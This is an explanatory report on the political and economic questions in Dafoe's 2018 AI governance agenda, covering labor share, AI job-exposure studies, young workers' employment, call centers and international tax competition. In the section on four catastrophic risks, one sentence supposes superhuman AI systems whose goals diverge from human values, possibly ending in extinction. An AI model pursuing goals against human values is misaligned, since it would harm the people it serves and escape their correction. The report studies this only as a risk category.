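# Political economy and transition questions in the 2018 AI governance research agenda

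## What the 2018 agenda is and what it asked

AI governance is the study of how humanity can best manage the transition to advanced artificial intelligence. It covers the institutions, incentives and politics around the technology, while the neighbouring field of AI safety covers the engineering problem of making AI systems behave as intended. Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018) was an early attempt to map the whole field of AI governance, in 53 pages of questions and references that Dafoe warned could feel like a "firehose". Much of the document concerns technical forecasts, weapons and arms races, but a good part concerns jobs, inequality, surveillance, relations between states and AI firms, and who ends up with the money. Those latter questions do not depend on a machine smarter than every human, and evidence on many of them has appeared since 2018.

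### Author, drafts and readers

Dafoe is a political scientist who had earlier studied the causes of war and peace. He was still at Yale in January 2018, when he presented an early version of the agenda in a talk, *Governing the AI Revolution* (2018). By May he was directing the Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI, then a group inside Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In its annual report, GovAI (2018) listed five full-time researchers and a network of affiliates, and named the Open Philanthropy Project, the Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute among its funders. The list of questions was too long for a group of that size to work through, and Dafoe wrote it to orient researchers new to the field, wherever they worked. He has since left GovAI, and was director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind when 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation,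 interviewed him in February 2025.

The agenda's first draft dates from July 2017 and version 1.0 from 27 August 2018. Dafoe wrote most of the text, and colleagues, mainly from GovAI, contributed substantially to some portions. The field then had more interested people than workable questions. In *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, Carrick Flynn (2017) blamed limited progress on "entangled and under-defined research questions" and on a lack of institutions able to absorb new researchers. A list that separated the questions was an obvious remedy for the first problem. Flynn later marked the post as no longer endorsed, so it is best read as one insider's view in 2017.

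Dafoe writes in the preface that the agenda is for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who prioritize extreme stakes, many of them in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. He therefore concentrates on extreme risks. He puts risks ahead of opportunities because risks often need earlier attention, markets are less likely to deal with them, and people mind losses more than they enjoy gains. He adds that this focus does not imply that extreme outcomes are probable. Given the focus on extreme risks, a moderate rise in unemployment falls outside the agenda's main concern unless it leads to something much worse, such as the failure of a democracy.

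Dafoe declines to say which question researchers should work on first. In a May 2018 interview, published as *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he explained that nobody yet knew which of the core problems were precise and separable enough to concentrate on. He advised people to get a general sense of the field and then choose based on their background, interests and insights. The agenda gives some general criteria (importance, tractability and neglect by others) and suggests, as a rule of thumb, that researchers start with whatever interests them.

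Dafoe does indicate some priorities. He introduces the questions on international security with the words "Potentially most importantly". He thinks the domestic questions matter less if human-level AI arrives within ten years, and he expects the questions about the world economy to matter most for as long as AI gives no strategic military advantage. The political and economic questions therefore had lower priority from the start, and how much lower depended on how soon one expected advanced AI to arrive and how militarily useful one expected it to be.

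### Three groups of questions

Dafoe sorts the questions into three groups and compares them to parts of building a new city. The first, the technical landscape, covers what AI systems can do, how fast they are improving and how hard it is to make them safe. It corresponds to builders knowing their materials, for instance whether steel is getting cheaper or stronger. The second, AI politics, studies how firms, governments, publics and researchers with different goals can end up harming one another, as a city's developers, residents and businesses can. The third, ideal governance, is like proposing a master plan, with the infrastructure, laws and norms of the best city that these people could agree to build. Dafoe thinks such a plan is useful well before anyone can carry it out, since rivals cooperate more readily when they can see what they would gain.

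The technical landscape takes up about nineteen pages, AI politics fourteen, and ideal governance four. Dafoe calls ideal governance the least developed of the three. The groups overlap. For example, a tax on the profits of AI firms raises a question of politics (who would resist it, and could they move abroad?) and a question of ideal governance (what division of the profits would people choose?).

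### How large a change counts as transformative

Dafoe defines transformative AI as "advanced AI that could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power". He chose this definition as a middle ground between two existing uses of the term. Holden Karnofsky of the Open Philanthropy Project had reserved it for AI that brings a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution, while others used it for the ordinary reorganization of an industry.

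Dafoe thought a broad concept would let researchers learn from the many people who study AI's effects without any revolution in mind, but could draw attention away from the largest effects. He chose a middle option partly because large changes can start small. Few people who saw the first domesticated plants or the first steam engines would have thought them revolutionary.

Because of the middle level, a document about extreme risks also covers jobs and market power. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Dafoe argued that extreme harm could follow even if AI algorithms and computer chips stopped improving, and people only collected more data, built more sensors and added more computers. His examples included mass unemployment, a world market in the hands of a few firms, universal surveillance, and armed robots that would fire on a crowd when soldiers would refuse. An earlier agenda, *Research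 Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), instead put job forecasts, inequality and basic income under short-term priorities, and kept the long-term part for systems that might surpass humans at most cognitive tasks.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) pointed out in *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* that the definition is circular, because it explains "transformative" by "radical" and gives no test for what is radical. They proposed two terms instead. "Transformative AI" would mean change on the scale of a single general purpose technology, such as electricity or the internal combustion engine, which spreads through the whole economy and prompts further inventions. "Radically transformative AI" would mean change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Both terms require an irreversible change in some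 important part of society. They describe a change by how general it is, how fundamental, and how large and sudden. In their example, nuclear weapons changed relations between great powers suddenly and permanently, but affected far fewer areas of life than electricity did.

The criticism is fair, because readers can't tell from Dafoe's wording whether, for example, a fall of five percentage points in workers' share of national income would count as radical. He does offer a standard in the agenda's introduction by comparing the possible changes to the nuclear revolution "or even the industrial revolution". But Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone put those two examples in different categories, with nuclear power in the lower and the industrial revolution in the higher.

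### The four catastrophic risks

Dafoe lists four sources of catastrophe. One is war between great powers, possibly nuclear, if AI speeds up a crisis beyond what humans can manage or tempts a state to strike before a rival pulls ahead. Another is building broadly superhuman AI systems whose goals do not fully match human values, which could end in extinction. Although war is political, Dafoe treats it under international security, and the mismatch of goals belongs largely to AI safety. The other two sources, robust totalitarianism and value erosion from competition, arise from how people hold power and compete for wealth.

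Robust totalitarianism is a dictatorship that AI makes very hard to remove. Dafoe has in mind a combination of lie detection, manipulation of people's social lives, autonomous weapons, and sensors and digital records that cover nearly everything a person does. Together, these tools could shift power from publics to elites, and above all to leaders. Democracies are at risk as well as existing dictatorships, because a government that acquires these tools can use them to stay in power.

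Competition between countries can erode their values even without a dictator. Suppose a country has a strict privacy law, and a rival scraps its own so that its AI firms can collect more data. The first country can keep the law and fall behind, or drop it and keep pace. If countries face such choices repeatedly, those that keep their values lose wealth and power to those that don't. Everyone may end up with less privacy than anyone wanted. The same mechanism affects wages, taxes and welfare. In *AI Governance*, the opening chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, Dafoe (2022) suggested that economic competition may already be eroding the values of privacy, equality and sustainability.

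All four risks are what economists call negative externalities, harms that fall on people other than those who cause them. These harms could cross borders and generations, and a firm or state that weighs only its own gains and losses will do too little about them. Dafoe therefore puts great weight on institutions. He thinks the right ones could radically reduce the risks and plausibly eliminate them.

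Dafoe's 2018 list of four risks does not include job loss or inequality, although the abstract names both among the "extreme governance challenges". The agenda connects them to catastrophe later, where it includes the distribution of wealth among the factors that decide whether a government is liberal and democratic. By 2022, the first of Dafoe's four risks had become "Inequality, turbulence, and authoritarianism", and he wrote that a fall in labor's share of income could erode the relative equality that supports democracy.

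### Labor share and capital share

The labor share is the part of a country's income that people receive for working, as wages, salaries and benefits. The rest is the capital share, which goes to the owners of assets such as machines, buildings, software and company stock. Many people receive both kinds of income, such as employees with a pension fund.

In an imaginary country of ten people, yearly income is 100. Work earns 60 of that, or 6 per person, so the labor share is 60%. One of the ten owns all the capital and collects the other 40, for a total of 46. Machines then take over some of the work, and the labor share falls to 40%. If total income stays at 100, each person earns 4 from work and the owner receives 64 in all. If the machines also double the country's income to 200, each person earns 8 from work, up from the original 6, and the owner receives 128. Her share of total income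 is 64% in both cases. Pay can therefore rise while the labor share falls, but inequality increases either way.

Dafoe's core economic argument is that inequality should rise as income moves from labor to capital, because people own capital much more unequally than they own the ability to work. He writes that the labor share was already falling, that AI will probably push it down further, and that with human-level AI it should become ever smaller. The rise in inequality depends on who owns the capital. If all ten people in the imaginary country held equal parts of it, the same machines would leave them as equal as before.

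### The political and economic questions

The table lists the agenda's political and economic questions in their original order. It omits the technical sections (1 to 3) and the parts of section 6 on weapons and arms races.

| Agenda section | Subject | Main questions |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | Forms of government | Will AI strengthen rulers, through surveillance, repression and persuasion, or citizens, through personal advisors and easier collective action? |
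| 4.2 | Inequality and job displacement | How many jobs will AI displace, how far will inequality rise, and what will the public then demand? |
| 4.3 | Public opinion | What could provoke a public reaction against AI, and could it lead to hasty regulation? |
| 5 | International political economy | Will a few firms capture most of the value? Will states build up national champions, or undercut one another's taxes? |
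| 6.2 | State control of AI research | When would a state close off AI research or treat it as a matter of national security? |
| 7 | Values and principles | What do different groups want from AI, and on which values could they agree? |
| 8 | Institutions and mechanisms | Which institutions could keep AI safe without opening the way to a tyrant or a tyrannical majority? |
| 9 | Positive visions | What simple picture of the benefits would persuade rivals to cooperate? |

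Four things may have happened to each of these questions since 2018. GovAI may have pursued it, meaning its staff or affiliates published work that tries to answer it. Other researchers may have taken it up. Economists and political scientists had their own reasons to study job loss and surveillance, and Dafoe cites many of them, so a large literature on a question doesn't prove that the agenda prompted it. Researchers may also have recast a broad question as a narrower one that they had a better chance of answering. Or they may have dropped it, so that no steady line of work exists.

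These outcomes can combine, as when GovAI does not work on a question but economists write about it every month. Dafoe set no order of priority and told people to specialise, so dropping a question does not break a promise. A dropped question is worrying if the harm Dafoe had in mind has since become more likely and nobody is studying it.

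## Job displacement and labor's share of income

The argument about jobs and inequality fills only two paragraphs of the agenda, in section 4.2. Dafoe writes there that AI "seems very likely to increase inequality between people", and he gives four reasons:

- Copying a digital product costs almost nothing, so one seller can supply everybody and collect most of the income. AI greatly widens the range of products that firms can digitize.
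- AI will displace middle-class jobs, and on the trends of 2018 the replacement jobs pay less.
- Income is moving from labor to capital.
- Capital is in fewer hands than the ability to earn wages.

Inequality could rise even if everyone stayed in work, either because people moved from middling jobs to worse ones or because the owners of capital took a larger share of total income.

Dafoe also suggests a link between digitization and the labor share. Citing a 2017 paper by David Dorn and colleagues, he writes that the growth of "superstar firms", which dominate their markets, plausibly drives the decline in labor's share. Suppose ordinary firms in an industry pay 70% of their income to workers, and one highly automated firm pays 30%. If the automated firm grows from a tenth of the industry to half of it, labor's share of the industry's income falls from 66% to 50%, even though no firm has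 changed its pay or staffing practices.

On digitization, Dafoe cites 2017 work by Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz on AI, income distribution and unemployment. On the labor share, he cites a 2018 paper by David Autor and Anna Salomons on whether automation displaces labor. He also lists several forecasts of the number of jobs at risk, including one by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who labeled some US occupations by how easily machines could take them over and then used a machine learning classifier to estimate the rest. Forecasts of this kind estimate which jobs machines could do, but employers may not automate those jobs.

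Economists already had a framework for what happens when employers do automate. *Cheaper AI, More Informality* (2026), a paper on AI in developing economies, summarizes this framework, in which Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo distinguish two effects. Machines take over tasks that people used to do, which lowers demand for labor. They also raise output and create new tasks for people, which increases demand for labor. The first effect was larger for industrial robots in the United States, where one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. But census data show that most current jobs are in occupations that did not exist in 1940. Both findings can be true because new occupations can appear over decades, while workers in particular towns lose jobs or pay within a few years.

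### How much depends on who owns the capital

Suppose the richest tenth of a country's people receive 30% of all labor income and 70% of all capital income. These figures are invented, but they match Dafoe's assumption that capital income is more concentrated than labor income. The table shows what the richest tenth receive out of a national income of 100.

| Case | From work | From capital | From equal payments | Total |
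|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor's share is 60% | 18 | 28 | 0 | 46 |
| Labor's share is 30% | 9 | 49 | 0 | 58 |
| Labor's share is 30%, and everyone gets an equal part of half the capital income | 9 | 24.5 | 3.5 | 37 |

If labor's share is *s*, and the richest tenth receive a fraction *a* of labor income and *b* of capital income, their share of all income is *sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*. Each percentage point of income that moves from labor to capital raises their share by *b* − *a* points, which is 0.4 in this example. A 30-point fall in labor's share therefore adds 12 points, but it would add nothing if *a* and *b* were equal.

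More equal wages would not be enough to offset a fall in labor's share of income to 30%. Even if AI made everyone's pay identical, so that the richest tenth got only 10% of labor income, they would still have 52% of all income, up from 46% at the start.

Changing who receives the capital income has a much larger effect. In the last row of the table, the richest tenth end up with a smaller share of income than before the machines arrived, even though labor's share has halved. Dafoe's conclusion therefore follows only if ownership stays roughly as concentrated as it is now. He gives no figures for that concentration, and although its existence is probably the least controversial step in his argument, the technology does not determine how long it will last. Whether a government could collect and pay out so much money is a question of tax policy.

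### Measuring which jobs AI could affect

To look for effects on employment, researchers first need to know which jobs AI could plausibly change. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, supplied a measure that later studies of the United States and Denmark both use. They took a US government database that breaks 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks, and asked of each task whether a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) would at least halve the time it takes, with no loss of quality. Each task received one of three labels:

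- **E0**, no exposure: the model saves little or no time, or makes the result worse.
- **E1**, direct exposure: the model alone would halve the time.
- **E2**, exposure with software: the model alone would not, but software that someone could build on top of it would.

Human raters and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, each labeled the tasks. The researchers then computed three scores for each occupation. Alpha counts only the E1 tasks, beta adds the E2 tasks at half weight, and zeta adds them at full weight. A job with ten equally important tasks, of which two are E1 and four are E2, scores 20% on alpha, 40% on beta and 60% on zeta.

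The average occupation scored 14% on alpha. On zeta it scored 46% according to the human raters and 55% according to GPT-4. Using beta, Eloundou and colleagues estimated that about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% in occupations with at least half. The results depend heavily on whether additional software is counted. By the human ratings, 3% of workers had more than half of their tasks exposed to the models alone, but up to 49% did when all the additional software was included.

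These results do not fit well with Dafoe's expectation that the middle class would bear the losses. Exposure tends to rise with wages. It also rises with the preparation a job requires, up to the fourth of the database's five levels, and then flattens or falls. Jobs that rely on programming and writing are more exposed than those that rely on science and critical thinking. Eloundou and colleagues note that earlier ratings of exposure to machine learning in general were not higher for better-paid work.

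But a high score doesn't mean that a job will disappear. Eloundou and colleagues deliberately did not separate tasks where AI helps the worker from tasks where it replaces the worker, and they did not predict timing. If a translator needs half the time for each page, her employer can keep half as many translators, translate twice as much, or even hire more translators because cheaper translation attracts new customers. The ratings also have weaknesses. The raters knew language models well but mostly didn't know the occupations, the researchers acknowledged that the 50% threshold was somewhat arbitrary, and barbers received a reasonably high exposure score. The ratings date from 2023, and AI systems can now do a good deal more.

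In *Extending "GPTs Are GPTs" to Firms* (2025), Labaschin, Eloundou and colleagues applied the same scores to 7,894 publicly traded US firms by multiplying the number of employees in each occupation by that occupation's exposure. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports that 17% of tasks were exposed directly and 47% with partial integration of language models into workplace software. The 47% is a beta score rather than a share of tasks. It adds the 17% to half of the roughly 60% of tasks that would need extra software. With full integration, the figure is 77%. Firms with more technology workers and more staff with AI skills were more exposed, so the companies that already use the most technology may also have the most to gain.

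GovAI lists this among its own research, so it has pursued Dafoe's question of how many jobs AI would displace, though in a narrower form. The exposure studies estimate how many tasks AI could speed up. GovAI also reports a randomized trial of legal work, in which AI tools raised productivity by 34% to 140% on most of the tasks tested. Such a trial is better evidence of what AI can do than a rater's guess, but it doesn't show what law firms will do with the time saved.

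### Young workers in the United States

The most detailed evidence on actual jobs comes from payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, use data from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with over 26 million US workers. They follow a fixed set of firms, which together employ between 3.5 and 5 million people, every month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sort occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compare how employment in each group changed after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

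Total employment in these firms rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no sign of widespread job displacement across the economy.

By contrast, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers at the start, there are now 89 in the exposed occupations and 110 in the rest, a gap of 19%, up from 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

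Firms have opened this gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more. The rate at which young workers leave their jobs has fallen since 2022, and it fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Base pay has not diverged the way employment has. Most of the young people affected were never hired, so a count of layoffs would miss them.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data on what people ask Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to do. Some users hand over a whole task, and others work through it with the model. Youth employment fell in occupations where people mainly hand tasks over, but not in those where they mainly work with the model. Among workers over 40, collaborative use was associated with slightly higher employment. This may be because language models are good at written knowledge, which is most of what a new graduate brings, and less good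 at what people learn from years of practice.

It is unclear whether AI caused the gap. The gap remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer occupations, or adjust for rising interest rates and remote work. Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Young workers' employment fell by about 18 percentage points more in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The difference shrinks to about 9 points after adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation, and to 8 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, with all the adjustments together. Graduates may have had a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI. Or AI may affect precisely the work that graduates do, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect it is supposed to isolate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave both possibilities open, although they find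 a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree.

They disclose two other weaknesses. Exposed and unexposed occupations were already diverging at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. They call their findings descriptive and make no causal claim. Still, the gap kept growing long after interest rates had peaked, and it is concentrated among the young and in jobs where people use AI to replace work. AI probably contributed to the gap, but nobody yet knows how much of the 19% it explains.

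### Chatbot users in Denmark

Unlike the American payroll records, a Danish study can test whether the firms and workers that actually use AI fare differently from those that don't. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed people in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, office clerks, journalists and teachers. Their main survey round, from late 2024, covers 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. They linked the responses to government records of each person's earnings, hours and occupation, then compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after chatbots arrived.

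They found no effect on earnings or hours, and their estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's release. The result also holds for daily chatbot users, for people who report large productivity gains, and in each of the 11 occupations. An earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), ruled out effects above 1% and put the average time saved at 3%, so the revision is slightly more cautious but reaches the same conclusion.

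At workplaces that encouraged chatbots, supplied them and trained staff to use them, 93% of workers had tried one on the job and 19% said they saved more than an hour a day. Most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other tasks. Some had new tasks, such as checking what the AI had written or drawing up rules for its use. These new tasks are a small example of the second effect in Acemoglu and Restrepo's framework, in which automation creates work.

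Danish records also show the American pattern of declining early-career employment in exposed occupations. But Humlum and Vestergaard find that firms that encourage chatbot use do not account for the decline. They hire and keep young workers at the same rate as other firms. If AI were replacing junior staff, one would expect the firms that use it most to cut back first.

The Danish comparison of firms that adopted chatbots with firms that didn't is the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the missing entry-level jobs, but it doesn't rule AI out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that such comparisons can miss effects that spread through the whole market or come from expectations. A firm without chatbots may stop hiring juniors because it expects to need fewer of them soon, or because a rival with chatbots has taken its customers. In both cases, AI would reduce hiring at a firm counted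 as a non-adopter. The Danish records also stop in December 2024, before the wide use of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. The American gap has widened since then. Both studies report the same pattern among young workers, and their conclusions differ mainly on its cause.

### Call centers

Customer service is an obvious place to look for displacement, since much of the work is answering questions in text or speech. In October 2026, *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, put the number of call center workers worldwide 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of the firm's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the last eight were lower than a year earlier, and the latest fall was the steepest.

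The decline in call center employment began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries, call center employment used to rise and fall with other office employment. After ChatGPT's release, it stalled or fell while other office jobs kept growing, so a general slump in office work is an unlikely explanation. The head of TaskUs, a large outsourcing company, has also said that AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25% to 50%.

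Fortune (2026), however, reported in May that offshore call centers were still growing. The economist Emma Harrington suggested to the magazine that AI makes it easier to trade labor across borders by removing language barriers. An early AI translation feature had already raised international exports on eBay by 17.5%. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) makes a similar case for the Philippines, whose outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and was still expanding.

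These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The Philippine figure covers a whole industry, including information technology and back-office work, while Revelio Labs counts call center workers. Employment can also grow in one country while falling worldwide, particularly if firms in rich countries respond to AI by moving the remaining work somewhere cheaper. The global decline is therefore real but modest so far, and Filipino workers may have gained from its first stage. It is unclear whether they will keep those gains as the software improves.

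### Do the replacement jobs pay less?

Dafoe's claim about lower-paid replacement jobs is harder to check, because researchers have to follow people after they move. Revelio Labs tracked call center workers in middle-income countries, and its findings support the claim. Half of those who changed jobs went into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. Only 10.8% moved into technical support, customer success, or software and data jobs, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher.

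In Denmark, by contrast, chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have changed occupation, and those who did tended to move into better-paid work. Their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. Many went into IT support and office jobs that require no formal qualification, which suggests that a chatbot can supply some of the expertise a newcomer lacks.

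Both groups include people who did not lose a job to AI. Danish workers who used a chatbot to get into a better occupation presumably chose to move, and some of the call center workers must have left by choice too. Most likely, AI helps some people move into better jobs and leaves others to look for similar work in a shrinking field, depending a good deal on what other jobs are nearby. Dafoe's premise holds for some workers, but the evidence doesn't support it as a general rule.

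### What has happened to labor's share?

The employment studies provide little evidence about a fall in labor's share of income, the step that matters most to Dafoe's argument. They measure jobs, hours and pay, but labor's share also depends on how much firms produce. For example, a firm with an income of 100 might pay 60 in wages. If AI raises its income to 120 and the wage bill stays at 60, labor's share falls from 60% to 50%, although nobody has lost a job or taken a pay cut. The Danish finding that earnings have not changed is therefore compatible with a falling labor share. Humlum and Vestergaard could not check whether the share fell because their data on firms' finances end in 2022.

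The earlier estimate of a 3% time saving suggests that any change in labor's share was small at that point. If that saving had turned entirely into extra income for employers, a labor share of 60% would have fallen to a little over 58%, and only in the occupations that use chatbots.

In the United States, weekly wages in highly exposed industries rose 16.7% from the fall of 2022, against 7.5% in the whole economy, according to figures cited in *GAGI* (2026), a paper that proposes an inequality-adjusted measure of national income. The paper treats this as an early sign of a growing premium for skill. Part of the increase could also come from industries hiring fewer young workers, which raises the average wage even if nobody's pay goes up. Either way, the figures suggest more inequality among workers, whereas Dafoe emphasized a shift of income from labor to capital.

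The case for a large shift of income from labor to capital remains mostly theoretical. Korinek (2024), then affiliated with GovAI, argues in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* that once machines can do everything a worker can, wages will fall as machines become more plentiful. In his growth models, labor's share drops dramatically under full automation. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) write in *Agentic Inequality* that AI agents able to run entire business processes could speed up the shift to capital. They add that the existing evidence is mixed and mostly predates such agents.

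Sharp and colleagues are also unsure about Dafoe's claim that digital markets favor a few winners. A dominant firm could use its data to build better agents, attract more customers and collect still more data. But if good agents become cheap and widely available, a small startup could do work that used to require a large staff. Several studies have also found that AI helps inexperienced workers the most, which would narrow gaps in pay. Those workers were using AI as a tool, however, and Sharp and colleagues doubt the benefit would last once agents do the whole job.

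### Displacement without mass unemployment

Evidence through mid-2026 points to some displacement but no mass unemployment. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them were in the more exposed occupations in November 2022. Employment growth in that group has since been 21 percentage points lower than among workers of the same age in less exposed occupations. By a rough calculation, even if AI caused the entire gap, the missing jobs would be less than 1.2% of all jobs in the sample, and some of the people who didn't get them will have found other work.

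Layoffs are a better guide to what has happened to people who already had jobs. *GAGI* reports that by the end of March 2026, US employers had announced 99,470 job cuts that they attributed to AI, about 3.5% of all cuts announced since 2022. The pace has increased, with 27,645 of these cuts announced in the first three months of 2026, or 12.7% of the total for that period. In March, employers cited AI more often than any other reason. Announced cuts may not all have happened yet, and a company may prefer to attribute to AI cuts that it would have made anyway. However, the figures also leave out jobs lost when employers quietly leave posts unfilled.

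This evidence doesn't rule out much larger effects, and forecasts vary widely, as Humlum and Vestergaard note. Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Total employment in the payroll data looks nothing like Amodei's forecast so far, but his five years run until 2030, and the decline has begun in entry-level office work. A shortage of junior jobs may also take years to have its full effect, because people who can't get hired in their early twenties will have less experience a decade later.

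## Redistribution and tax competition between countries

Equal payments out of capital income could more than offset a fall in labor's share, but a government first has to collect the money. In section 5 of the agenda, Dafoe raises the possibility that profitable AI companies might leave a country if supporting and retraining displaced workers becomes a burden on them, and move to countries that impose lighter burdens. Other governments might then cut taxes to keep their firms, in a race to the bottom that leaves every country with less to spend on welfare. As a remedy, Dafoe suggests a global tax system that countries negotiate and enforce together. He acknowledges that countries may not need one, because AI assets and markets could be too "territorially rooted" to move.

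In section 4.2 he limits the worry to "slow scenarios", in which other forms of transformative AI do not arrive for many decades.

### When a tax cut pays

Suppose countries A and B each have AI firms with profits of 100 and tax those profits at 25%, collecting 25 each. A then cuts its rate to 15%, and firms move 80 of B's profits to A. A now collects 27 on profits of 180, while B collects 5 on the remaining 20. If B makes the same cut, the profits return and each country collects 15.

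| | B keeps 25% | B cuts to 15% |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps 25% | A 25, B 25 | A 5, B 27 |
| A cuts to 15% | A 27, B 5 | A 15, B 15 |

Each country collects more by cutting its rate, whatever the other does, so both cut and together collect 30 instead of 50. They may then cut further. With both at 15%, a country that cut to 9% would collect 16.2, up from 15, if 80 of its rival's profits again moved to it.

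All of this depends on the assumption that 80 in profit moves. If *m* is the amount that moves, A gains from cutting first only if 0.15 × (100 + *m*) is more than 25, so *m* must be more than about 67. If only 50 moved, A would collect 22.5, less than the 25 it collected before the cut. When *m* is between 40 and 67, neither country gains by cutting first, but each would have to follow if the other cut.

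Smaller cuts need much less profit to move before they raise revenue. A cut from 25% to 24% raises revenue once about 4 of the rival's 100 in profit moves, although a single percentage point also gives firms less reason to move it. Whether a cut raises revenue depends on how much profit moves for a given difference in tax rates.

### What an AI firm can move

A firm that moves profits of 80 from a country with a 25% tax to one with a 15% tax saves 8 a year, so it will move them only if doing so costs less than that. The cost depends on whether the firm has to move buildings or only the profits in its accounts.

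For buildings, the closest evidence from the agenda's own institution is GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, a December 2025 report by Amelia Michael. It estimates that building and running a 100-megawatt data center costs a similar amount in the United States and the United Arab Emirates. The US has cheaper energy, a more hospitable natural environment and an established data center industry, but its buildings cost more and its permits take longer. Michael calls the estimates provisional. Public data are scarce, nobody had yet built a data center of that size in the UAE, and her model ignores differences in how long large sites wait for a grid connection.

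If the totals are roughly right, lower costs are not why American firms are going to the Gulf. Michael suggests that subsidies, other business that the investment opens up, or a hedge against delays at home may attract them. Data centers are not tied to one territory, however, because a tax break or a subsidy can settle the choice between two sites that cost about the same. Firms can therefore choose fairly freely where to build a data center, but they can hardly move it afterwards, since the building and its grid connection stay in place.

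Even before construction, tax seems to matter less than speed. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) modeled a data center of the same size in ten countries. In the US version, which is worth about $10 billion over its life, losing the usual state tax incentives costs the owner $338 million, compared with $353 million for a six-month delay and $543 million for a one-year delay. Chips and other computing equipment make up most of the investment and cost about the same everywhere, so a subsidy has to be very large to change the ranking of countries. Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that a government able to approve projects quickly can ask for something in return, such as a commitment to pay tax. State incentives are not a national tax on profits, so these figures don't measure *m*, but they do suggest that a country can charge more tax than its neighbors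 if it also approves projects faster.

Milin argues in *Why Doesn't the US Tax Its Big Corporations More?* that the US taxes corporations less than comparable countries do and could tax them more without becoming less competitive.

Profits are much easier to move between countries than buildings. For example, an AI company might earn 100 a year from a data center and customers in a high-tax country. If a subsidiary in a low-tax country owns the rights to the AI model and charges the company 80 a year to use it, the high-tax country can tax only the remaining 20, even though the data center and customers are still there. Tax authorities can challenge the price, but it is hard to estimate what an independent buyer would have paid for a model that the firm licenses to nobody else. Morning Star's *Britain losing £600m a year from US exemption* reports that Britain's public accounts committee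 warned in July 2026 of "significantly high" risks in how the country's tax authority deals with multinationals that divert profits across borders.

Dafoe's two possibilities can both be true of the same firm. Its customers stay where they are, as do its data centers for as long as they last, but the profits from its software can move. The assumption that 80 of 100 would move is plausible for reported profits but much too high for existing buildings.

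### The global minimum tax

In July 2021, 130 countries backed a minimum tax of at least 15% on the profits of large multinational companies. Biden (2021) said in *Statement by President Joe Biden on Today's Agreement of 130 Countries* that the world was close to an agreement to halt the race to the bottom. Countries negotiated the tax through the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, for reasons that had little to do with AI, but it is the closest thing so far to the global system that Dafoe asked about.

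The minimum tax, known as Pillar Two, applies to companies with yearly revenues above €750 million. If a company pays less than 15% in some country, three rules determine who collects the difference:

- Under a **domestic top-up tax**, the low-tax country collects it.
- Under the **income inclusion rule**, the parent company's home country collects it if the low-tax country does not.
- Under the **undertaxed profits rule**, other countries where the company operates collect whatever is still missing.

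If a tax haven charges an AI firm 5%, the firm will still pay 15% in total, so the haven can't attract it with the lower rate and may as well collect the other 10 points itself. *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) reports that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda expect large windfalls, despite earlier fears that companies would leave. Ireland expects €5 billion from the top-up tax next year and €3 billion a year in the longer term (The Irish Times, *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year*, 2026).

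The tax limits competition between countries but does not end it. In the two-country example, it would rule out the cut from 15% to 9% but not the one from 25% to 15%. OECD secretary-general Mathias Cormann said in 2021 that the package "does not eliminate tax competition, as it should not", in a release that appears in Charity Tax Group's *130 countries and jurisdictions join bold new framework for international tax reform*. The expected revenue was about $150 billion a year worldwide, according to the same release.

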